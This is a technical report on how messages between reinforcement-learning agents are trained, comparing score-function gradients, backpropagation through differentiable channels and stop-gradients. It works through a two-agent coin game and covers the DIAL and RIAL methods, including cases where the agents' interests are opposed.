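# Backpropagation through messages between agents that share a network

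## Agents, rewards and the two ways to train a message

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents, such as warehouse robots, cars on a road or players in a game, in one environment. Each agent usually observes only part of the environment, so exchanging messages can help. Researchers often let the agents learn the content of these messages through training.

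Most agents in this literature are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that training changes a little at a time. The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent whose network takes the message as input. Designers have two main ways to improve the sender's messages. They can treat a message as an action, which training makes more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. Or they can connect the two networks during training and calculate how the receiver's error would have changed if the message had been slightly different. The choice affects how fast agents learn and whose results are used to correct the sender. The second effect matters when the sender and receiver earn different rewards.

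### Policy, return, Q-value and advantage

At each step an agent observes something, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s. For example, a commuter who takes the ring road on half of all mornings and drives through town on the other half has a policy that gives each route a probability of 1/2.

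The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. If the commuter's reward is −1 for every minute on the road, a drive of 24 minutes has a return of −24. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting favours reaching a reward sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

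Returns depend on luck, so the theory works with averages. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Say the ring road takes 24 minutes on average and the town road 36. At the junction the Q-values are −24 and −36. The value V(s) of being at the junction is the expected return under the policy as it stands, here −30. The advantage of an action is the difference:

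A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

That gives +6 for the ring road and −6 for the town. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each action. They are useful because their sign shows whether to raise an action's probability (positive) or lower it (negative), as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In practice nobody knows the true averages, so a program subtracts a learned estimate of V from the observed return. A drive of 26 minutes against an expected 30 therefore counts as +4.

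### Team reward and individual reward

When there are several agents, a team reward is one number that every agent receives, like tips that waiters pool and split equally. Individual rewards are separate numbers, like tips that each waiter keeps. A waiter who pools tips gains by telling a colleague that the party at the door is generous, but one who keeps their own tips may do better to stay quiet and take the table.

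Albrecht and colleagues describe agents that walk around a grid and collect items. Under a team reward, every agent receives +1 whenever any agent collects an item. Under individual rewards, only the agents that took part in the collection receive +1, and the rest receive 0. Individual rewards can coincide most of the time, or they can sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is always another's loss.

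Much of the field assumes a team reward. In *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines the cooperative problem as one where all agents share a single joint reward, but each has a local policy that maps its own history of observations to actions. Because the agents observe different things, they have something to tell one another. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) argue that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees part of the situation. Their agents share one return, though. When agents have individual rewards, seeing different things can equally give them a reason to withhold information or mislead one another.

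### Backpropagation, and how to cut it

Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how bad the output was. A common choice is the squared difference between the return the network predicted and the return it should have predicted. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the weights, and gradient descent uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

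A network is a nest of functions, each layer taking the previous layer's output, so the chain rule of calculus supplies the derivatives. Take the smallest case with two layers. An input x and a weight u give an intermediate value h = u·x. A second weight w gives the output y = w·h. The loss is L = (y − t)², where t is the target. Then

∂L/∂u = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂u = 2(y − t) · w · x

Backpropagation evaluates this product starting at the loss. It computes 2(y − t), multiplies by w to get the derivative with respect to h, then multiplies by x to get the derivative with respect to u. It reuses each intermediate result for all the weights further back, so one backward pass is enough for a network of any depth.

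A stop-gradient is an operation that passes a value forward unchanged and blocks derivatives on the way back. Placing one between h and y in the example leaves the output, the loss and the derivative for w, 2(y − t)·h, unchanged. But the derivative for u becomes zero, so the first layer learns nothing from this loss.

Designers sometimes stop gradients deliberately. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent with an encoder, a network that summarises how the other agents behave, and a policy that takes the summary as input. By default, the policy's gradient flows back into the encoder and changes the summary to suit the policy. A designer who wants the encoder to learn only from predicting the other agents' actions stops the gradient at the summary. A very common way of learning values also stops a gradient. It moves V(s) toward the target r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next situation, and treats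 the target as a constant even though it also contains V.

Now suppose u belongs to one agent, w belongs to another, and h is the message between them. The calculus is the same, but the expression above is now the derivative of the receiver's loss with respect to one of the sender's weights. This is a cross-agent gradient. A differentiable channel is a link that carries messages as real-valued activations, so that this derivative can pass back along it during training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe such a message as another activation layer, and the agents on either side as a single large network.

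### Why a sampled symbol blocks the chain

Many messages are discrete, such as a bit, a word or one of ten signals. The sender's network then outputs a probability for each symbol, and the program samples one. Albrecht and colleagues model communication by splitting each agent's action into a part that affects the environment and a part that other agents can observe but that doesn't change the environment.

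A small change to one of the sender's weights shifts the probabilities slightly, but the sampled symbol either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so backpropagation has no slope to multiply by. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) therefore defines the gradient of any sampling operation as zero in its notation. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) represents a calculation as a graph of fixed and random steps, where a random step blocks the path from the weight to the cost.

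The score-function gradient gets round the block by asking a different question. It leaves the drawn symbol alone and asks how the weight changes the probability of drawing it. Let x be the message, p(x; θ) its probability under the sender's weights θ, and f(x) the return that followed. Then

∂/∂θ E[f(x)] = E[ f(x) · ∂/∂θ log p(x; θ) ]

where E stands for the average over messages. The derivation is short. The average return is the sum of p(x; θ)·f(x) over all symbols. Only p contains θ, so only p needs differentiating, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p. That leftover factor p turns the sum back into an average, which a program can estimate by sampling.

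A sender with two symbols makes a useful check. Let it send 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and 0 otherwise, with average returns R₁ and R₀. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when the symbol was 1 and −p when it was 0. Averaging gives

p·(1 − p)·R₁ − (1 − p)·p·R₀ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

which is what one gets by differentiating the average return pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀ directly. So θ rises if 1 pays better than 0. No derivative of the return appears anywhere. The sender's update needs a number, and it makes no difference whether that number came from a network, a simulator or a human with a scorecard.

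REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the standard algorithm built on this formula. It runs a whole episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to that sum. The estimates are noisy because the return after one message also depends on everything that happened later. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities sum to one and the derivative of one is zero. With V(s) as the baseline, the difference is an estimate of the advantage.

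Schulman and colleagues compare the score function with what they call the pathwise derivative, which runs through the sampled value itself. The score function works under looser conditions, including discrete messages and discontinuous returns, but it tends to be noisier, often in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. The pathwise derivative also becomes noisy when a small change early in a long calculation has large effects later.

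The noise is a serious problem for long messages. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) trains senders that write strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows about 10⁵⁶ full-length strings. Trial and error will sample almost none of them. The receiver is also learning, so a string that earned no reward early in training might earn some later.

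Derivatives can pass through a random message if it is a computed number plus noise that doesn't depend on the weights, because for any given draw of the noise the message still changes smoothly with the weights. Choosing between separate symbols blocks the derivatives, but Havrylov and Titov use a workaround. The program adds a particular kind of random noise to the symbols' log-probabilities and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to one. This produces a smooth blend of symbols that approximates a draw. In the "straight-through" variant, the receiver gets only the top-scoring symbol on the forward pass, and the backward pass uses the derivative of the blend instead. The resulting gradient is biased, but it carries the receiver's error back to the sender.

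### Shared weights without shared gradients

With parameter sharing, all agents run copies of one set of weights, each on its own observations, so they can still act differently when they observe different things. The number of weights stays constant however many agents there are, and every agent's experience trains the same weights. The drawback is that all agents have the same policy. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two agents that must end up at two different landmarks, which calls for different policies. Adding each agent's index number to its input should fix this in theory, but a network may fail to represent several distinct strategies.

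Sharing parameters and passing derivatives between agents are independent choices, although either can be described as "the agents share a network". A gradient can cross between two agents with entirely separate weights, provided a differentiable channel connects them. If the agents exchange sampled symbols instead, no derivative crosses, even when their weights are identical. Foerster and colleagues trained a sampled and a differentiable version of their system, each with and without shared weights.

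The confusing case is the one with both. Write θ for the shared weights, m for the message and L for the receiver's loss. The derivative of L with respect to θ has two parts:

dL/dθ = (effect through the receiver's copy, with m held fixed) + ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

The product at the end is the cross-agent gradient. A stop-gradient on the message removes it and leaves the other term. That term still changes the sender's future messages, because the sender also uses θ, but this change is a side effect of the receiver learning its own task. The term doesn't measure whether a different message would have helped.

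### Whose reward the training serves

With the score-function gradient, the designer picks the number that multiplies the log-probability. It can be the sender's own return, the team's, or another agent's. In Havrylov and Titov's game, the sender describes a picture and the receiver has to find it among others. Their REINFORCE sender learns from the loss on the receiver's choice, although no derivative passes through the message. A sender becomes selfish because of the usual arrangement with individual rewards, not because its messages are sampled. In that arrangement, each agent's return reinforces its own actions, including its messages, so the sender learns to send whatever increases its own return.

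A differentiable channel reverses the default. Whatever loss sits at the receiving end reaches back into the sender's weights unless someone inserts a stop-gradient. If that loss comes from the receiver's reward, the update makes messages more useful to the receiver, whether or not the sender gains anything. When a program minimises the sum of both agents' losses, the sender's weights u receive

∂L(sender)/∂u + ∂L(receiver)/∂m · ∂m/∂u

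and the two terms can point in opposite directions. For the waiter who keeps personal tips, the term from the waiter's own loss favours silence about the generous party and the term from the colleague's loss favours announcing it.

Under a team reward, it hardly matters whose loss trains a message, because both agents' losses represent the same goal. The choice between sampling and backpropagating then mostly affects noise and speed. Lazaridou and Baroni take their main examples from that setting, and argue that only a discrete channel keeps a simulation genuinely multi-agent, because each agent must then treat the other as part of its environment. If the agents have individual rewards, the single large network has several losses, whose gradients may conflict at the middle layer that carries the message. Knowing that the agents share weights, or that their messages are differentiable, is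 not enough to tell whose reward an update to a message serves. One has to trace the derivatives for each update.

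## A two-agent example worked by hand

In a game small enough to solve by hand, the weight that produces a message can receive an update of +0.393, −0.393 or 0, depending on whose return the program differentiates and along which path. The game, its numbers and the general table built from them are this report's own analysis, which cites published results where they support or test a step.

### The game

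The sender hides a coin in one hand and the receiver guesses which hand holds it. Let s = +1 stand for the right hand and s = −1 for the left, each with probability 1/2. The sender sends the number m = w·s, where w is the sender's only weight.

The receiver sees m and guesses "right" with probability σ(v·m), where v is the receiver's only weight and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the coin is in the right hand, m equals w and the guess is correct with probability p = σ(w·v). If the coin is in the left hand, m equals −w and the guess is correct with probability 1 − σ(−w·v), which also equals p.

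The receiver earns +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the sender earns the opposite. Their expected returns are

J(receiver) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

J(sender) = 1 − 2p

At w = v = 1, p is 0.731, so the receiver expects 0.462 per round and the sender −0.462. The sender's hint is giving the coin away. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), here 0.197, and the chain rule gives

∂J(receiver)/∂w = 2p(1 − p)·v = 0.393

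In what follows, a positive update raises w and makes the hint clearer.

### Five updates to the sender's weight

The first gradient to compute is that of the receiver's loss, backpropagated through the message. A program normally has no access to J, so it samples a guess, records the receiver's return G, and differentiates the loss −G·log π(guess | m). Schulman and colleagues call this a surrogate loss, because its gradient matches the gradient of the true objective on average. After a correct guess, G is +1 and the derivative of log p with respect to w is (1 − p)·v, so w moves up by 0.269. After a wrong guess, G is −1 and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p·v, so w moves up by 0.731. The average increase, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.731 × 0.269 + 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.393. Both updates make the hint clearer, even though the hint costs the sender money.

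If we keep the same path but multiply by the sender's own return, which has the opposite sign, w moves down by 0.269 after a correct guess and by 0.731 after a wrong one. The average change is −0.393.

This calculation requires the receiver's policy in a differentiable form, which a rival may not share. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a private model of every other agent's policy from public observations. Agents in its game meet in pairs. One decides how much to donate, and the other receives a benefit larger than the donor's loss, then rates the donor. Later partners see the rating. The learner backpropagates its own expected return through the chain from its donation to the rating to what future partners give. It reached 99% of the return under full cooperation, the same as with direct access to the other policies. Four baselines that did not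 use this chain, including the standard algorithms DDPG and TD3, converged to constant outputs wherever the task required reacting to context. The other agents followed fixed policies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all agents learn this way simultaneously.

The sender can also treat its message as an action. Let it send m = w·s + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ = 0.1. The derivative of the log-probability of the drawn message with respect to w is ε·s/τ², and the score-function gradient multiplies this by the sender's return. Write f(m) for the sender's expected return after message m. Integration by parts gives

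E[ f(m) · ε·s/τ² ] = E[ f′(m) · s ]

The right-hand side is the slope of the sender's return, averaged over slightly noisy messages. It comes to −0.3929, against −0.3932 without noise. A sampled message that happens to point more clearly at the coin loses slightly more often. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a "signaling gradient" for senders, calls this plain policy gradient biased because it is independent of the receiver's action. The coin game is a counterexample, since the receiver's action determines the sampled return and so enters the gradient.

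The score function needs many samples, though, because it multiplies the return of ±1 by a number whose typical size is 1/τ, which gives the update from one round a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging until the standard error is a tenth of the true value takes about 65,000 rounds, or about 51,000 with a baseline subtracted. Backpropagating through the message instead takes 27 rounds. The score function needs even more rounds when the message is less noisy, about 6.5 million at τ = 0.01. Schulman and colleagues make the general point that the pathwise derivative, unlike the score function, allows a deterministic limit.

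With a stop-gradient on the message, the gradient for w is 0. The receiver's weight still gets a gradient of 2p(1 − p)·w = 0.393, so training keeps increasing the receiver's reliance on a message that no update is changing.

The derivative of the sum of both returns is also 0, because one agent's gain is always the other's loss and the sum is therefore zero for every w. The derivatives do pass through the message here, but +0.393 and −0.393 cancel.

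| Rule for updating w, at w = v = 1 | Opposed interests | Aligned interests |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's loss, backpropagated through the message | +0.393 | +0.393 |
| Sender's own return, differentiated through the receiver's policy | −0.393 | +0.393 |
| Noisy message, score function on the sender's own return | about −0.393 | about +0.393 |
| Stop-gradient on the message | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of both returns | 0 | +0.786 |

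### The estimator and the return are separate choices

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) gives a real example of the table's third row, where the sender samples its messages and learns to choose them using its own return. The paper trains pairs of agents on small matrix games, where each combination of actions has set payoffs. Each agent's network has separate outputs for its action, its message and a baseline, and REINFORCE trains the action and message outputs. In one of the learned examples, an agent clearly signals what it will do next.

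In *VQEL* (2025) and in Havrylov and Titov's picture-finding game, a REINFORCE sender learns from the receiver's loss instead. Doing the same in the coin game would give about +0.393.

A program can also backpropagate through the noisy message w·s + ε, using either agent's return. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) describes how to do this even when the channel carries only whole numbers. The sender adds random noise to a real number and rounds the result to an integer. Both agents draw the same noise from synchronised random-number generators, so the receiver can decode the integer as though the original number had arrived with noise added. The backpropagated gradient is unbiased, unlike the straight-through gradient.

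### When both agents want a correct guess

If the sender also earns +1 for a correct guess, the receiver's loss and the sender's own return give the same update, +0.393. Their sum counts the same reward twice and gives +0.786, a larger step in the same direction. We could not tell from the trained messages whose return had shaped them.

Havrylov and Titov compared their straight-through method with REINFORCE in a picture-finding game where both agents share one loss. After 400 updates, the straight-through gradient estimate made an acute angle with the true gradient more than 99% of the time, so its bias did little harm. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge. But it did better when messages were a single symbol long, perhaps because avoiding bias matters more than reducing variance in such an easy setting.

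Most pairs of agents are neither perfect partners nor perfect rivals, so suppose the sender earns c times what the receiver earns. The receiver's loss still gives +0.393, the sender's own return gives 0.393·c, and the sum gives 0.393·(1 + c). At c = −0.5, the three values are +0.393, −0.197 and +0.197. Training the sender on the sum would then make the hint clearer, while training it on its own return would lead it to withdraw the hint.

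### Where repeated updates lead

When the agents' interests are aligned, both weights grow and the receiver learns to guess correctly almost every time. Garrido-Merchán (2026) analyses nearly the same game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, with payoffs of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each agent earns 0.5 without communication and 1 with a two-symbol channel. Swapping the meanings of the symbols works equally well, so separate training runs can produce incompatible codes. In the coin game, w = v = −1 does exactly as well as w = v = 1.

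The point w = v = 0 is also an equilibrium, since both derivatives vanish there. Messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, which game theorists call babbling. Gradient training moves away from this point after almost any small disturbance, because using a slightly informative message reduces the loss, as does making messages more informative once the receiver uses them even slightly.

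Suppose the agents have opposed interests and each follows its own return. Starting from w = v = 1, the sender weakens its hint while the receiver trusts it more. Eventually w turns negative, and the hint points to the wrong hand. The receiver's trust then falls until v also turns negative and the receiver guesses the opposite of the hint. In response, the sender goes back to pointing at the right hand. With very small steps, w² + v² stays constant because the sender's contribution to its change cancels the receiver's. The two weights therefore circle the babbling point forever, and the receiver's reward averages zero over each circle.

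Backpropagating the receiver's loss into both weights makes them grow instead of circling, so p approaches 1 and the sender loses nearly every round. The sender could do better by staying silent, but the revealing protocol survives because the sender's return never enters the update to w. This contradicts Garrido-Merchán's claim that in learned communication an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, whatever the architecture. The claim is reasonable when each agent's weights are trained on that agent's own return.

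For senders that do follow their own return, Garrido-Merchán cites a limit from economics that Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants to choose an action equal to it. The sender would prefer the action to be higher by a bias b. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing. A wider channel doesn't raise these limits.

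### One weight for both agents

Parameter sharing in this game means w = v = u. The chance of a correct guess becomes σ(u²), and at u = 1

dJ(receiver)/du = 2p(1 − p)·2u = 0.786

Half of this gradient, 0.393, comes through the receiver's copy of the weight with the message held fixed. The other half comes through the message and is the cross-agent gradient.

A stop-gradient on the message removes only the second half, so u still rises by 0.393 and the sender's hints still become clearer. Therefore, an improvement in the messages during training is not evidence that a gradient flows between the agents.

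Sharing also causes problems when the agents have opposed interests. Suppose each agent's return adjusts the weight only through that agent's own copy. The sender contributes −0.393 and the receiver +0.393. The two contributions cancel at every value of u, so the weight never moves. The network also cannot represent a sender that misleads a trusting receiver, because w·v = u² is never negative. Separate weights would remove both problems, as would an extra input that distinguishes the two roles.

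### Pairing every action with every return

In most systems, a sender also takes actions of its own. Let agent i have weights θᵢ, let πₖ be the probability of the action that agent k took given its observation and incoming messages, and let Gₗ be the return of agent l. If the channel is differentiable, the derivative of agent l's expected return with respect to agent i's weights is

∂E[Gₗ]/∂θᵢ = E[ Σₖ Gₗ · ∂log πₖ/∂θᵢ ]

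This follows from a general theorem by Schulman and colleagues, which multiplies the log-probability gradient of each sampled choice by all the losses downstream of it. The formula omits time steps; strictly, each action pairs only with rewards that come after it. In the sum, the k = i term covers agent i's own action, and the other terms cover other agents' actions, which depend on θᵢ through the messages agent i sent.

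For one sender and one receiver with separate weights, there are four products. The cells give what each does to the sender's weights.

| | Sender's return | Receiver's return |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sender's action | Trains the sender's action to benefit the sender | Trains the sender's action to benefit the receiver |
| Log-probability of the receiver's action | Trains the message to benefit the sender | Trains the message to benefit the receiver |

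The team gradient, which is the gradient of the summed returns, contains all four cells of the table. The gradient of the sender's own return contains only the left column. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) proves convergence results for both cases, using the whole table for a cooperative team and a single column for a self-interested agent.

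You can't tell which cells a program uses just from the fact that its agents have individual rewards. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017) trains units for combat in StarCraft. Each unit has its own reward, based on changes in the health of the units and enemies it is dealing with, and all units share one set of weights. Their actions are continuous and deterministic, so the gradient has no log-probabilities. Instead, it multiplies the derivative of agent j's action by the slope of agent i's Q-value with respect to that action, then sums these products over every combination of i and j. The sum covers the whole table, so the method increases the team's total reward even though each unit has a separate reward.

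### What summed individual losses leave out

When agents have individual rewards, an easier option is to give each agent k the loss Lₖ = −Gₖ·log πₖ, add the losses and run backpropagation once. Unlike adding up the agents' returns, this keeps only the pairs with k = l, the diagonal of the table, because each loss multiplies an agent's return by the log-probability of only that agent's action.

The differentiable channel then carries each of these losses back to every agent whose messages influenced the action. With separate weights, agent i's update is

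E[ Gᵢ · ∂log πᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ Gₖ · ∂log πₖ/∂θᵢ ]

The term before the plus sign trains agent i's action on agent i's return. The sum after it trains agent i's messages on the returns of the agents that receive them.

The gradient of the summed individual losses omits the product Gᵢ · ∂log πₖ/∂θᵢ for every other agent k. This product measures how a message affects the sender's return by changing the receiver's action. For example, a driver who tells a rival about a free parking space may lose the space, and the product would include the resulting drop in the driver's return. The sender's own gradient and the team gradient both include this product, so the gradient of the summed individual losses equals neither.

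In the coin game, the sender has no action apart from its message, and the summed losses reduce to the receiver's loss. The three objectives give three different updates:

- Summed individual losses give +0.393.
- The sender's own return gives −0.393.
- The sum of both returns gives 0.

The gap disappears when all agents share the same return G. The diagonal then sums to G times the log-probability of the joint action, whose gradient is already the team gradient. The whole table sums to the same quantity multiplied by the number of agents. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), the CommNet paper, uses this product of one shared return and the joint log-probability. Replacing the shared return with separate ones in such a program is a small code change that leaves the path of the derivatives the same but changes the objective being optimised.

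*Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes a later system, IC3Net, as several large networks with common weights, each controlling one agent and maximising that agent's reward. Each large network also contains the modules that produce the other agents' messages. Unless something stops the gradient at those modules, the description is accurate for the actions but not for the continuous messages, which are trained on the rewards of the agents that receive them.

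### When a reply carries the effect back

Recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from one step to the next, allow a partial exception. Agent i's message at one step can change agent k's reply at the next, and the reply can change what agent i does after that. The summed losses include the log-probability of agent i's later action multiplied by agent i's own return. Backpropagation can carry the gradient of that term back through the reply to the original message.

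For example, let the sender's message be m = w·s and let the receiver reply with n = c·m, where c is now a weight of the receiver. If the sender's next action depends on n, the sender's loss L gives

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂n · c · s

The sender's own result now contributes to the gradient for its message, through the receiver's weight. Foerster and colleagues also include such paths in their differentiable system. They compute the gradient for a message as the sum of two terms. The first is the message's effect on the receivers' prediction errors at the next step, and the second is its effect on the messages those receivers send. The second term uses the gradients of those later messages, so the calculation can continue through many exchanges.

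A reply lets the sender's return train the original message, but only through the sender's later choices. Suppose a stranded driver radios their position to a dispatcher, who radios back directions to a garage and also sends a tow truck. If the agents' individual losses are summed, the driver's return can train the driver's message through the turns the driver makes after hearing the directions. Sending the tow truck is the dispatcher's action, so only the dispatcher's return trains the message through it, however much the truck helps the driver.

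## DIAL: the receiver's prediction error trains the sender

The idea of training a sender on the receiver's error goes back to Foerster and colleagues. In 2016 they compared this method, which they called DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), with the more obvious approach of treating a message as an action, which they called RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning). Their agents share a team reward and exchange messages of a few bits. During training, one program has access to all the agents' networks, as when engineers train robots in a simulator. After training, each agent runs on its own and only the bits pass between them.

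### Messages as actions, messages as activations

Both methods build on deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict Q-values. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted Q-value, except that 5% of the time it picks at random to keep exploring. After each step, the program adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the prediction and a target, which is the reward plus the highest Q-value predicted for the next step. It treats the target as a constant.

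In RIAL, the network has separate outputs for the Q-values of ordinary actions and of messages. If a sender sends 1 and the team does better than predicted, the Q-value of sending 1 in that situation rises. Like a score-function gradient, this update uses only the return that followed the message and no information about how the receiver used it. Foerster and colleagues also had to turn off experience replay, a standard technique that retrains a network on old episodes, because the other agents had changed since those episodes.

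In DIAL, the network outputs Q-values for the actions and, for each bit of the message, a real number that is not a Q-value. This number skips the action-selection step and goes straight into the receiver's network. The receiver's squared error therefore has a derivative with respect to the number, and backpropagation carries that derivative into the sender's weights.

DIAL also needs fewer outputs than RIAL. An 8-bit message has 256 possible values, so RIAL needs 256 outputs for it, while DIAL needs only 8. DIAL's gradient also indicates how to adjust every bit of the message, whereas RIAL's error corrects only the Q-value of the message the agent sent.

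### Noise in training, bits in use

Between sender and receiver is a component called the discretise/regularise unit. It turns the sender's output m into the message m̂ in two different ways:

- During training, m̂ = σ(m + noise), where σ is the sigmoid and the noise usually has a standard deviation of 2.
- In use, m̂ is 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Training with noise prepares the agents for the rounding. If the sender outputs m = 1, there is a 31% chance that the noise pushes the sum below zero and makes the message look more like a 0. At m = 6, the chance is about 0.1%. Training therefore favours large positive and large negative outputs, where rounding changes little. In one task, the outputs clustered around the centre without noise and split into two groups with it.

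Noise also limits how much information one number can carry. Without it, a sender could pack several bits into the decimals of a single message, and rounding would destroy them. Foerster and colleagues measured this loss, using weaker noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, in a game where agents have to convey a digit from 0 to 9, which takes four bits. Rounding reduced the agents' score to about 0.7 of its training value when they could send only one bit, but did not lower it when they could send four.

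### One update, step by step

The program first plays a whole episode. At each step, every agent's network takes in its observation, its memory, its previous action, its index and the messages from the step before. The network outputs Q-values and a new message. The program picks the action, puts the message through the noise unit and delivers it at the next step.

Then the program works backward from the last step. As in ordinary Q-learning, it computes the prediction error ΔQ for each agent, which is the target minus the predicted Q-value of the chosen action, and adds the gradient of (ΔQ)² to a running total.

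The messages need a second quantity, μ(a, t), which is the derivative of later squared errors with respect to the message that agent a sent at step t:

μ(a, t) = Σₖ [ ∂(ΔQ(k, t+1))²/∂m̂(a, t) + μ(k, t+1) · ∂m̂(k, t+1)/∂m̂(a, t) ]

The sum runs over the receivers k. Each receiver contributes two terms, the message's direct effect on k's next prediction error and its effect through k's reply. The program already has μ(k, t+1) because it works backward. No agent receives the last message, so its μ is zero.

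Finally, the program multiplies μ by the derivative of the noise unit and by the derivative of m with respect to the weights, adds the result to the running total and updates the weights. The printed pseudocode adds the total to the weights, which would increase the errors. It should subtract the total, since the accompanying text describes a regression toward the targets.

Suppose agent A sends a message to B, B then sends a message to C, and C acts on it. Raising B's message by one unit would lower C's squared error by 0.6. Raising A's message by one unit would raise B's message by 0.5 and lower B's own squared error by 0.1. For A's message, μ is then −0.1 + (−0.6 × 0.5) = −0.4, so training raises A's message. Three quarters of μ comes from C's error, although A sends nothing directly to C.

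A receiver can also remember a message and use it several steps later. The printed formula leaves out the gradient from that later use, but ordinary backpropagation through a recurrent network includes it.

The chain of derivatives requires complete episodes, so it is awkward to combine with methods that learn from single stored steps. To solve this, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) stored whole episodes separately and marked the steps at which a message got through, in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, only the sender knows which of two exits is correct, and it can message the receiver only by using a working phone booth. The agents first learn to find the booth, then use DIAL to learn what to say. Without DIAL, the receiver did no better than guessing.

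### Better predictions and higher returns

DIAL's sender learns from the receiver's outcomes only in a limited sense. The receiver's reward enters the update through ΔQ, and the chain rule gives

∂(ΔQ)²/∂m̂ = −2 · ΔQ · ∂Q/∂m̂

The update changes the message to raise the Q-value of the receiver's action if that action turned out better than predicted, and to lower it if the action turned out worse. This makes the prediction more accurate. The update doesn't measure whether a different message would have led the receiver to a better action, because the receiver picks the action with the highest Q-value, and that choice switches abruptly between actions, so it has no useful derivative.

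In the coin game without the noise unit, suppose the receiver predicts a Q-value of v·m·g, where g is its guess, +1 for right and −1 for left. The actual reward is s·g and the message m is w·s, so the squared error is (1 − w·v)² in every round. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to 2(1 − w·v)·v. At w = v = 1 the prediction is perfect and the update is 0, whereas backpropagating the loss of a receiver with a sigmoid policy gave +0.393. At w = 2 and v = 1 the receiver already uses the message correctly, but the update is −2, which weakens the message because the predicted reward of 2 is too high. This is harmless here because a receiver that picks the higher Q-value guesses correctly whenever w·v is positive.

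Training the sender on the receiver's prediction error can do harm when the channel can't carry everything the sender knows. Suppose the sender sees two coin flips, a and b, each worth +1 or −1, and can send one bit. The receiver then chooses u, also +1 or −1, and the team earns 10a + b·u.

| The bit reports | Receiver's mean squared error | Team's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 0 |
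| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 100 | 1 |

A receiver that knows *a* can predict almost exactly what the team will earn but doesn't know what to do. Training on prediction error favours reporting *a*, although only reporting *b* would earn the team anything. Lower prediction error and higher reward go together more often than this example suggests, because agents that can predict the results of their actions usually choose better actions.

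*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) introduced COMA-DIAL, a later variant that trains messages on the receiver's choices instead. The receiver has a policy, and its loss is the negative log-probability of its action multiplied by an advantage. Backpropagating this loss changes the message to make actions with positive advantages more likely. In a game where a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to move to, and the team's reward depends on the listener's distance from the target, COMA-DIAL's average return was −13.1, compared with −22.3 for DIAL with the same noise unit. COMA-DIAL also trains with a central network that evaluates all the agents' actions together, so the change in the loss used to train messages may explain only part of the improvement.

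### A sender whose own error averages zero

Foerster and colleagues use a small game to explain why RIAL can get stuck where DIAL doesn't. The sender sees a random bit s₁. The receiver sees another random bit s₂ and picks action 1 or 2. The team earns +1 if the sum of s₁, s₂ and the action number is even, and −1 otherwise. A receiver that knew s₁ could earn +1 every time.

Before the agents have a protocol, the receiver's action doesn't depend on s₁. Whatever the sender sees and sends, the team wins half the time and earns 0 on average. RIAL's sender predicts a return of 0 for each message, so its average error is also 0. Single rounds produce errors of +1 and −1, but these move the Q-values at random and don't favour either message.

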